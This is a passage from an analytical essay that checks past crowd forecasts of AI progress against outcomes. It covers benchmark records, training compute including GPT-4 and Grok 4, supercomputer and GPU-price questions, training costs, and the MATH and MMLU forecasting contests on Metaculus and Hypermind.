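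Prieto suggested that forecasters had anchored on the current record. As weeks passed without a new result, they lowered their forecasts towards the existing score, and somebody published an improvement after forecasting closed. On an index of image classification performance, the community's first forecast for June 2021 was close to the eventual result, but the forecast fell while the question was open.

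A two-month forecasting period with no new record should not have changed forecasts much. Suppose researchers break a benchmark's record twice a year on average, at random times. The chance of no new record in two months is then e^(−1/3), or 72%, and the chance of at least one in the next four months is still 1 − e^(−2/3), or 49%. A forecaster who isn't sure of the rate should lower their estimate a little after two months without a record, but not nearly enough to justify a range a few hundredths of a point wide.

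A record score also cannot get worse, so if almost all of a forecast's probability is on the current score, any error will be an underestimate.

Anchoring doesn't explain every surprise. The June 2021 result on Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes, came in at the 96th percentile of the community's forecast, but the community had predicted a score below the one already listed on Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark records. Prieto could not explain the mismatch. On WikiText-103, a language benchmark, the rules restricted how developers could train eligible models, and people struggled to find out which published scores counted. In both cases, forecasters may have been wrong about the current best score as well as about future progress.

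### Tests on which scores stopped rising

On a few benchmarks, forecasters expected progress that did not happen. One was WikiSQL, which tests whether a system can turn a question in plain English into a database query. Forecasters expected the best accuracy to rise from 87.8% in June 2021 to 91.6% in February 2023, but it stayed at 87.8%.

SQuAD2.0, the second version of the *Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, requires a system to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and to decline the more than 50,000 questions that the articles don't answer. The best exact-match rate was 90.94% on all three of the tournament's dates. The median forecast rose from 90.74% for June 2021, the first date, to 91.85% for February 2023, the last, so the same score fell from the 88th percentile of the forecast distribution to the 11th.

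The largest proportional overestimate was for Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game that also appears in the weakly general AI question. Forecasters predicted the highest score by a system without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.48 million points, but the record remained at 43,791.

AI could probably have scored higher. Before the tournament, Uber's *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* described an algorithm that reached level 159 and could also use human knowledge of the game, which the Metaculus question ruled out. According to Amer's *Machine Learning Pwns Old-School Atari Games*, the algorithm went on to beat other games and help robots explore real environments. Once a game counts as solved, researchers have little reason to work for months on raising the score.

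Lost interest is also a plausible explanation for the WikiSQL and SQuAD2.0 results, although there is less direct evidence for it. A benchmark score rises only if somebody trains a system for the test, runs it and publishes the result under the right conditions. An unchanged record can therefore mean either that the technology stopped improving or that researchers moved to harder tests, and it is impossible to tell which from the leaderboard alone.

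The Montezuma's Revenge forecasts were also better than their medians suggest. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), the community's median was 1.08 million, about 25 times the result. Yet the community earned 156.4 points, while a flat forecast would have earned 0. Many forecasters had put a large share of their probability on the record staying the same, while others had favored scores near the top of the range, so the median fell between the two groups.

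The outcome percentile works badly here because forecasters put much of their probability on the exact result that occurred. Prieto's spreadsheet puts both Montezuma's Revenge results at percentile 0, which would normally mean that forecasters were far too optimistic, even though the January 2022 forecast had the best accuracy score of all 69. For WikiSQL in June 2021, where forecasters had also put a high probability on no change, the spreadsheet lists percentile 50.

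### How strong the evidence of underestimation is

Of the 32 benchmark outcomes, 15 were above the 75th percentile of the forecast. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the expected number would be 8, and if the questions were also independent, the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.6%. The average percentile of the outcomes was 63, about two and a half standard errors above 50.

But the 32 questions covered only 13 measures, most of which appeared two or three times with different dates. A jump in a record in mid-2021 also raises the result for every later date. On One Billion Word, a language benchmark, the best perplexity was 20.25 in both January 2022 and February 2023, and both outcomes fell in the top quarter. The recount treats this one improvement as two successes, and it also counts the single stall on Montezuma's Revenge twice.

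Two of the 13 measures were indices of image classification and object detection, which presumably changed along with scores on ImageNet and COCO. The same few dozen people also made most of the forecasts within four months of one another, so a shared mistake would affect many questions.

A cautious way to handle the repeats is to average the percentiles for each measure first, so that each measure counts once. The average across the 13 measures is then 62, nearly the same as before, but its standard error rises from about 5 to as much as 8. With a standard error of 8, an average that far from 50 would arise by chance roughly one time in seven. The best estimate is still that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, but the evidence is much weaker than it appears from the count of 15 out of 32.

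Prieto's use of the Metaculus prediction may also exaggerate the misses, because that aggregate pushed forecasts towards the extremes. The community prediction was sometimes closer. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021), the community median for January 2022 was 59.3, with a quarter of the probability above 61.92 and an eighth above 65. The result of 63.3 was therefore at about the 81st percentile of the community prediction, compared with the 93rd percentile of the Metaculus prediction. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on semantic segmentation on Cityscapes be* (2021), the community median for February 2023 was 84.48, slightly above the result of 84.4, while the Metaculus prediction of 84.00 was too low.

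The data also contain small discrepancies. For example, Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021) lists a result of 121.13, while the spreadsheet lists 123.71, and one of the object detection questions has a similar gap. Using the lower results would reduce the average percentile by about one point and leave the count of 15 unchanged.

Sorting the benchmark questions by date produces a more interesting pattern:

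| Date forecast | Benchmark questions | Outcomes in the top quarter | Average outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 7 | 77 |
| January 2022 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| February 2023 | 11 | 3 | 47 |

The underestimate is large at four months, smaller at ten months and absent at almost two years, which fits the anchoring explanation. For June 2021, forecasters mostly assumed nothing would change, while for 2023 they assumed continued improvement, which happened on some tests but not others. On COCO, for example, the median forecast for February 2023 was 63.49 and the result was 65.40, so forecasters anticipated most of the gain.

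The pattern has other possible causes. Five of the 11 questions for 2023 excluded models trained on extra data, which may have slowed the rise in eligible scores. The last round also closed in April 2021, after the new COCO record had reminded forecasters that scores could move. And with about ten related questions in each row, the trend could be partly luck. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the tournament's short-range underestimates carry over to forecasts made years ahead.

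### Accuracy and forecasting range

Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score:

Log score = log₂(f(x) / u)

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability density the forecast gave to the true answer, and *u* is the density of a flat forecast over the same range. A flat forecast scores 0, each extra point means twice as much density on the true answer, and a negative score means the forecast did worse than a flat one.

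The average score when the tournament questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. The typical tournament forecast put about 1.6 times as much probability density on the true answer as a flat forecast would have, while the typical forecast across the site put about 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero.

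The comparison is somewhat unfair. A Metaculus employee pointed out in reply to Prieto that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Two very poor forecasts of graphics-chip prices also lowered the average, which would be 0.93 without them.

The benchmark questions had an average score of 0.79, but nearly all of it came from four questions on Montezuma's Revenge, WikiSQL and WikiText-103, where forecasters had put a lot of probability on the current record and it did not change. The other 28 averaged 0.04, barely better than a flat forecast. Ten of the 15 outcomes in the top quarter had negative scores. Anchoring on the current record therefore scored very well when the record stayed the same, but badly on most of the other questions.

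Prieto found no relationship between the log score and the time from closing to resolution, even after allowing for the category of question, but the estimate was too imprecise to offer much reassurance about long-range forecasts. Its 95% interval ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per day, or about ±0.7 points per year. The average score was only 0.701, so the data do not rule out that one extra year of waiting erased the forecasts' entire advantage over a flat forecast. The longest gap was only about two years, less than half the distance to the median date for general AI in mid-2026.

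The number of forecasters had no detectable effect on accuracy either. Between 26 and 100 people answered each question, and Prieto suspected that adding people to a crowd of that size makes little difference.

### The earlier series and the questions still open

Metaculus had run another series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of its site. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. By the time of Prieto's analysis, 34 of the questions had resolved, 23 with a yes or no and 11 with a number or date. He found no evidence of bias in the forecasts for either type of question.

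These forecasters were also more accurate, with an average log score of 1.766 on the 11 numeric and date questions. That could reflect greater expertise or easier questions. The lack of bias in this series does not contradict the tournament's benchmark result, because the series was too small to split by category and opposite errors could have cancelled out there too. The series may also overlap with the 2021 sample, since Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* included questions from what appears to be the same part of the site.

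There was weak evidence that forecasts on the yes-or-no questions were underconfident. Prieto's best-fitting correction roughly doubled the log odds of each forecast, which would turn a 70% forecast into 85%. The confidence interval was wide and just included the possibility that no correction was needed.

In discussion after publication, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to that point. He did not assume the underestimation would continue, because forecasters might have learned from the experience, as he had. Metaculus responded by opening a question on how much the community would continue to underestimate benchmarks.

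One later result from the tournament, however, was lower than forecast. The miniImageNet benchmark tests whether a system can recognise a category from a single example. In the Metaculus question *What will the state-of-the-art performance on one-shot image classification*, the community expected a best score of 88.1% in December 2024. The result was 86.11%, the same score recorded in February 2023.

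Some of the longest questions resolve in mid-December 2026, almost six years after they opened. In Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Object Detection Performance Index* (2021), the final median forecast for the index is 188, with an interquartile range from 162 to 220. The index's actual value was 135 in February 2023. Forecasting on that question continued until March 2025, so the forecasts to check will be those from early 2021, which covered about as long a period as the AGI forecasts do now.

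The ImageNet question due at the same time may be less informative. Its median forecast was about 93.7%, but *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, explains that many of the test's labels are wrong or ambiguous and that the best models already exceed 95% with improved labels. A score below the forecast on the original labels could therefore reflect flaws in the test instead of slow progress in image recognition.

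## Training compute and cost records

Prieto found that forecasters overestimated growth in computing power, based on ten tournament questions. Six were about supercomputers, two about the price of graphics chips, and only two about training AI systems. Those two are part of Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), in which forecasters predicted the size of the largest training run up to each of several dates.

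Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that developers use to train a model. It matters here because models trained with more compute have tended to score better on benchmarks. The question used petaFLOPS-days as its unit. One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one petaFLOPS-day (86,400 seconds at that rate) is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

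### The largest run, date by date

| Date | Median forecast (interquartile range), petaFLOPS-days | Median in FLOP | Result, petaFLOPS-days | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 16,229 (8,407 to 31,621) | 1.40 × 10²⁴ | 13,542 | 1.17 × 10²⁴ |
| February 2023 | 57,278 (26,933 to 116,672) | 4.95 × 10²⁴ | 31,713 | 2.74 × 10²⁴ |

Each forecast is the Metaculus prediction when forecasting closed in early 2021. The medians were too high by factors of 1.2 and 1.8, but both results fell inside their interquartile ranges. Each range covered roughly a factor of four, so forecasters had allowed for errors of this size.

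The spreadsheet that Prieto published contains a mistake about January 2022. It puts the result at the 12th percentile of the forecast, which is impossible because 13,542 is above the 25th percentile of 8,407. A better figure can be worked out from the quartiles. Compute grows by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure distances on a logarithmic scale:

ln(13,542 / 8,407) / ln(16,229 / 8,407) = 0.72

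The result was therefore 72% of the way from the 25th percentile to the median, at about the 43rd percentile. The community prediction gives the same answer. Metaculus lists its median as 16,980, with an interquartile range from 7,718 to 37,330. Correcting the mistake raises the median outcome percentile of the ten compute questions from 21 to 25, so Prieto's finding for the whole category changes little.

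A copy of the question from October 2024 shows another result, 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, which is probably a display error rather than the answer for a later date. Metaculus displayed it beside the January 2022 forecast and its scores, and two months later displayed the same forecast and scores with a result of 13,500. The larger number is also almost nine times the community's upper quartile. After such a large miss, it would be surprising for the community to have scored better than a flat forecast, as it did.

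### What GPT-4 does to the February 2023 result

The official answer for February 2023 covers only the training runs that people outside the companies knew about. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until 14 March 2023, four weeks after the question's date. The question's title refers to the most compute "ever used", which would include GPT-4.

OpenAI did not say how much compute it used. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the training hardware and the length of the run. That is about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days, nearly eight times the official result and more than twice the forecast's upper quartile.

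The quartiles alone show that GPT-4 would have landed in the top quarter of the forecast. Getting a more exact percentile requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If it was a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper quartile was 0.674 standard deviations above the median. GPT-4 would then have been

0.674 × ln(243,000 / 57,278) / ln(116,672 / 57,278) = 1.37

standard deviations above the median, at about the 91st percentile. With the official result, the outcome was at the 29th percentile and the median was 1.8 times too high. With GPT-4, the median was 4.2 times too low.

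Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "low-precision", but the forecast median would again be too high only if GPT-4 used less than a quarter of that amount. Even at half of Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 would still be in the top quarter of the forecast distribution.

The largest known training run can't be larger than the largest actual one, so secrecy can make forecasts look too high but never too low. One could defend the official answer by saying that forecasters were predicting what the public would know, but in 2021 they had little reason to distinguish known runs from actual ones. The two training questions therefore give no good evidence that forecasters expected too much compute. Prieto cautioned that the answers to most of the tournament's questions date from before or shortly after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

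Two other Metaculus questions were directly about GPT-4, and they had different outcomes. One, *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), opened in January 2022. The community's final forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the question resolved in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, matching Epoch's estimate. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.6. Forecasters could update their predictions for seven months after GPT-4's release, so the final forecast may have benefited from outside estimates.

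Barnett (2022), in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked for the same quantity that November. The final community forecast was 3.89 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the forecast on Tamay's question. Epoch's estimate is 5.4 times as high as the community forecast. Metaculus resolved Barnett's question as ambiguous, presumably because OpenAI had not disclosed the figure, so the track record does not include this apparent underestimate.

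Question writers can avoid some of this trouble by saying in advance whose estimate will count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, has asked whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Its rules rank developers' own statements first, then Epoch's estimates, and provide for consulting experts if Epoch stops publishing them. This makes an ambiguous resolution less likely, but a company can still keep a model secret until after the deadline.

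### Supercomputers and graphics chips

The six supercomputer questions used TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Its speeds are in exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

| Question | Median forecast (interquartile range) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined speed, June 2021 | 3.17 (2.87 to 3.99) exaFLOPS | 2.80 |
| Combined speed, November 2021 | 3.95 (3.47 to 4.47) exaFLOPS | 3.04 |
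| Combined speed, November 2022 | 5.42 (4.72 to 6.17) exaFLOPS | 4.86 |
| Fastest machine, November 2022 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.49) exaFLOPS | 1.10 |
| US share, June 2021 | 30.3% (26.0% to 36.3%) | 30.6% |
| US share, November 2022 | 38.6% (31.6% to 45.7%) | 43.7% |

All four speeds were below the median forecast, but the questions overlap heavily, so the results are weaker evidence of a consistent overestimate than four independent misses would be. In November 2022 a single machine supplied 1.10 of the combined 4.86 exaFLOPS, so a delay to one large project could lower both the top speed and the combined speed. The two questions on the US share don't measure the pace of computing, because the share can rise when other countries build less or report fewer of their machines.

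The ranking also had little to do with AI training. Prieto pointed out that some of the fastest machines on it had no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most large models. A company could build a huge GPU cluster without affecting the ranking if it never submitted the machine.

The worst forecasts in the tournament were about GPU prices. Forecasters predicted how much performance a buyer could get per dollar from the best available GPU, measured by G3D Mark, a test of how quickly a chip draws 3D graphics. For June 2021, the median forecast was 62.9 points per dollar and the result was 40.8. For January 2022, forecasters expected 68.8 and the result was 23.2, about a third of the forecast.

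Chip prices had jumped, though the chips had not become slower. Prieto blamed demand from cryptocurrency miners and supply chains disrupted after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters had assumed the usual steady improvement and given almost no probability to a shortage.

The June 2021 forecast had the worse log score, −8.07 against −5.67, even though its median was closer to the result. Its interquartile range was only about 5 points wide, compared with 10 points for the January 2022 forecast, so it assigned even less probability to a large miss. A log score of −8.07 means the forecast put about 1/270 as much probability density on the true answer as a flat forecast would have.

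These two results count as slow progress in Prieto's tally, and they were slow progress for someone buying a graphics card. But they are weak evidence of how much AI developers could train, because developers were also spending more. A company that doubles its budget can train a larger model even if each chip costs 50% more.

### Training costs and cluster sizes

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), which opened in June after the tournament, asked about spending directly. For the most expensive run of 2023, Metaculus lists a median forecast of $127.7 million, with an interquartile range from $60.3 million to $213.7 million. The result was $178 million, at about the 65th percentile, so the forecast was somewhat low but reasonable. Only 17 people had made a prediction.

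Cost figures like this are estimates that depend on how much of the hardware's price analysts assign to each training run. A company uses a cluster for many jobs over several years, so analysts usually count only part of the purchase price toward a single run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* follows that method and estimates that spending on the largest models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

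At Epoch's growth rate, a cost of $178 million in 2023 would rise to about $430 million in 2024 and just over $1 billion in 2025. The community's median forecasts, which appear to be for the same two years, were $379 million and $873 million, so forecasters expected growth close to the trend.

Metaculus had published no clear result for a later year by November 2025. Its site then showed $734 million for the question, without a year or a label identifying the figure as a forecast or a result. The forecasting range also stops at $1 billion. Forecasters can give the probability that the cost will exceed that limit but not by how much, so their forecasts don't show whether they expected $1.5 billion or $15 billion.

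Forecasters did worse on the size of training clusters. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* (2023) opened in August for forecasts of the number of GPUs in the largest training cluster by the end of that year. According to Metaculus, the median forecast was 27,900, with an interquartile range from 23,650 to 33,550. The result was 50,900, about 1.8 times the median, even though the question had only a few months to run. However, only seven people took part, so this was hardly a crowd forecast.

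The forecasts of GPT-4's training compute, the cost of the largest training run in 2023 and the size of the largest cluster that year were all too low. All three questions opened after the tournament closed, whereas the tournament's own compute forecasts were too high. The three errors are not independent evidence, because larger clusters make larger and more expensive runs possible. But these questions concern AI training itself, so they are more relevant to AI progress than the questions about supercomputer rankings or graphics card prices.

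### The annulled question about a government finding

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that someone had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required companies to report training runs above the same threshold.

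By January 2025 the community's forecast had reached 90%. Metaculus then annulled the question on 20 January, the day President Trump took office. Metaculus gave no reason on the question page. *House Document 119-28* (The White House, 2025) confirms that Trump revoked Biden's order the same day, which is the likely reason. Without the reporting rule, the government no longer had an obvious way to make the finding.

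Forecasters seem to have been right about the technology. Epoch AI had calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold. The release came slightly later than the extrapolated date, but only a month after the annulment and more than ten months before the deadline.

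The 90% forecast would have earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if the order had stayed in force and the government had made the finding, or 0.81 if officials had failed to act. The question was annulled, so the forecast received neither score. Even a forecast that is right about AI can depend on something else, in this case whether a new president would keep a reporting rule.

### The largest known runs since 2023

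In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. Epoch estimated that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. That is more than 180 times the official result for February 2023 and about 24 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

Epoch also found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had kept that pace after Grok 4, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either the largest runs grew more slowly or companies stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to measure them.

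There is clear evidence that developers now disclose less about training compute. In a mid-2025 list of models that probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gave no compute figure for several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

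An error that large could change whether a forecast looks too high or too low, because the medians on the tournament's two training questions were within a factor of 2.2 of the official results. The method also makes compute records less useful as separate evidence of progress, because a model gets a higher compute estimate just for being surprisingly capable.

Companies certainly have the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Twenty such runs add up to about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same data center could match Grok 4's training compute in about five weeks. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

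The remaining entry in the 2021 Metaculus question may be too low. Forecasting closed in March 2025, and Metaculus plans to resolve the question at the end of 2030. In October 2024 the median forecast was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days (6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP), with an interquartile range of 7.02 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days. By mid-2025, Grok 4's training compute had nearly reached the lower quartile. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run would reach the median in early 2027, and the Wisconsin site could supply that much compute in about six weeks.

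Forecasters on another question, listed beside Tamay's in November 2025, expected much more compute. It asked when developers would release models that used various multiples of GPT-4's compute, and the median date for 10,000 times as much was 31 May 2029. Using Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that is 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 30 times the older question's median and over a year earlier. Many of the older question's predictions may be out of date.

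The forecast for a more distant outcome is so uncertain that it is almost useless. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* asks how large the largest training run will be before the world economy grows by more than 30% in a year. In June 2026, when eight people had answered, the median was 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, but the range ran from 4.1 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10³⁹, a factor of more than ten billion.

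Companies also have reasons not to use all their hardware for one enormous training run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how they first use large amounts of compute on experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but it did not do much better in evaluations than smaller models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A forecaster who correctly predicts the size of the largest run could therefore still be wrong about what the best models can do.

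## Scores on the MATH and MMLU tests, 2021 to 2025

Benchmark scores reflect what models can do more directly than training compute does. People who argue that forecasters underestimate AI often point to scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU.

MATH consists of problems from contests for strong American high school students. A problem might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. The system has to produce the answer (686) itself, so guessing earns almost nothing. When researchers published the test in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, 2023) reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% when given an hour for 20 problems and no calculator. In a comment on the essay, Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's question about the best MATH score by 2025, said he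 had looked through the problems and many, perhaps most, needed only routine steps. The low early scores may have made the test look harder than it was.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from practice exams. A medical question might describe a patient's symptoms and offer four diagnoses. Guessing earns about 25%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020. Cotra and Piper put the expert level at 89.8%, roughly what people at the 95th percentile of each exam would score.

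### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had worked on both tests, opened an AI forecasting contest on Hypermind. Hypermind had collaborated with Metaculus on the earlier tournament, but Metaculus had no part in this one. Users had until the end of September to forecast the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

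| Benchmark | Hypermind forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecast's 90% interval. On MATH, the forecast implied that any score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

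The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model trained on extra mathematical text. Accounts differ on whether it appeared on the day of the deadline or the day before. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if Google had waited a week, the question would have resolved near that score and the forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low. Hypermind's users expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Minerva nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early, at the first deadline.

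Machine learning researchers probably would not have done better. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts in advance, so this is only an impression.

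Forecasters had reasons to allow for a jump in scores. A reader of Steinhardt's review pointed to LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Hardly anyone had tried MATH by mid-2021, and a low score on a new test can mean that researchers have not yet worked on it. The reader admitted that this was easier to see in hindsight.

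### Whether the interface caused the miss

Hypermind users forecast by choosing a probability curve. On some questions the site capped the curve's standard deviation, so very unsure forecasters had to appear more confident than they were. They also couldn't combine several curves, as they could on Metaculus, to show that the record score would probably stay the same but might rise sharply.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit mattered on MMLU. He gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without it. On MATH, he had not used the maximum width, and he was about 90% confident that the result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. The interface therefore explains some of the MMLU miss but little of the much larger MATH miss.

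A separate forecast supports this. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software with no such limit. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

Low effort may have contributed too. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four dates, and 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payment was about $20 per person per date. A participant in a later round recalled that Hypermind displayed the current record, which may have anchored people who knew little about the subject. Prieto suspected similar anchoring in the Metaculus tournament.

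Later writers often describe the forecasters whose predictions missed in broader terms than the evidence supports. Cotra and Piper call them superforecasters, a term for people with an excellent record on short-term questions, but Steinhardt had recruited them through Hypermind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the contest as evidence that experts underestimated progress. It adds that forecasters underestimated it again in 2023, because the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. That forecast was Steinhardt's own, and the 41st percentile means that progress on MATH was slightly slower than he had expected.

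### Metaculus's forecasts after Minerva

Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, within a week of Minerva's release. Forecasters had to predict the best scores as of the three remaining Hypermind dates, under the same rules. They could read in the background text, which survives in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, that the 2022 result had been well outside Hypermind's intervals.

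Two weeks later, Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) recorded most of the community's medians. The MMLU median for 2023 comes from a reader's comment on the same post.

| Test and date | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2024 | 83% | probably 91.1% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 88% | about 98% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 83% | 86.4% |
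| MMLU, June 2024 | 88% | at least 86.4% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | 93% | about 93% |

Only the 2023 scores are firm. In March 2025 Metaculus displayed 91.1 beside the MATH question without a date. This is probably the result for June 2024. It is unlikely to be a forecast for June 2025, because the record had already reached 94.8% by January. The MMLU figure for 2024 is a minimum, since a record score cannot go down.

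The 2025 figures come from *simple-evals*, a table of test results that OpenAI stopped updating that July. The table lists OpenAI's o3 model at 98.1% on MATH and 93.3% on MMLU. According to a footnote in *simple-evals-continue*, a copy of the same code, OpenAI tested its newer models on MATH-500, a smaller set of similar problems, so the 98.1% is only roughly comparable with scores on MATH itself. Another company's model may also have scored higher. In the autumn of 2025, Metaculus still listed both questions as awaiting resolution.

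For June 2023, the Metaculus community's forecast was about four points too high on MATH and three points too low on MMLU. The upper quartile of its MATH forecast was 83%, so if that forecast was roughly symmetrical, the actual score fell somewhere in the high 30s as a percentile of the forecast distribution.

Whether the community's MATH forecast was too high or too low depended on which systems were eligible. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. The paper reporting that score also described a better way of choosing among the model's answers, which added about ten points, but the method's training data broke the question's rules. If it had been allowed, the result would have been around 80%, and the forecast would have been too low. That August another team reached 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code, and readers of Steinhardt's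 review disagreed about whether Metaculus's wording allowed this. One of the test's creators argued that the result should not count, because a short script can solve many contest problems by trying every possibility.

The longer forecasts on MATH were less accurate. The community was about eight points too low for 2024 and ten too low for 2025. Errors near the top of the scale also look small when measured in points. The 2025 median implied that the best system would still get 12% of the problems wrong, but o3 got about 2% wrong. On MMLU, the three-year forecast of 93% was almost exactly right. Steinhardt found it particularly striking at the time because it implied that one model would match specialists across dozens of subjects.

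### Steinhardt's comparison of the crowds

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts on 17 July 2022 and reviewed them a year later alongside those of Metaculus and Hypermind.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind users, mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus community, mid-July 2022 | 74% | 83% |
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's users could revise their forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after the date Steinhardt used for himself and Metaculus, and could read his published reasoning. Even so, they did worst overall, because the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. On MATH, Steinhardt thought they had arguably done better than he or Metaculus had, since their range was narrower and still contained the result.

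The Hypermind median on MMLU was low even by the standards of mid-2022. The record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* calculates what a model with the strengths of both would score:

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

Hypermind's users therefore expected the best model a year later to do worse than a combination of two existing models. One participant wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021, which would explain the low prediction.

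Steinhardt started his MATH forecast from the trend in the record score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the test appeared. Another year at that rate would have taken it to 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed that the score would rise 60% as fast, which gave 71%. He and his students then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as training on more data and choosing better among its answers, and again arrived at about 71%. They put the chance of no significant progress at around 12%, to allow for the possibility that nobody would publish a relevant model.

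Steinhardt raised his median forecast for MATH from 71% to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, so the two forecasts were not entirely independent. His errors on MATH and MMLU add up to 7.8 points, as do those of Metaculus, although he judged Metaculus to have done slightly better.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the claim that the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. That claim is too strong to base on two forecasts. Both results fell well inside the community's range, but they would also have done so if the range had been much too wide.

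### What the XPT groups expected

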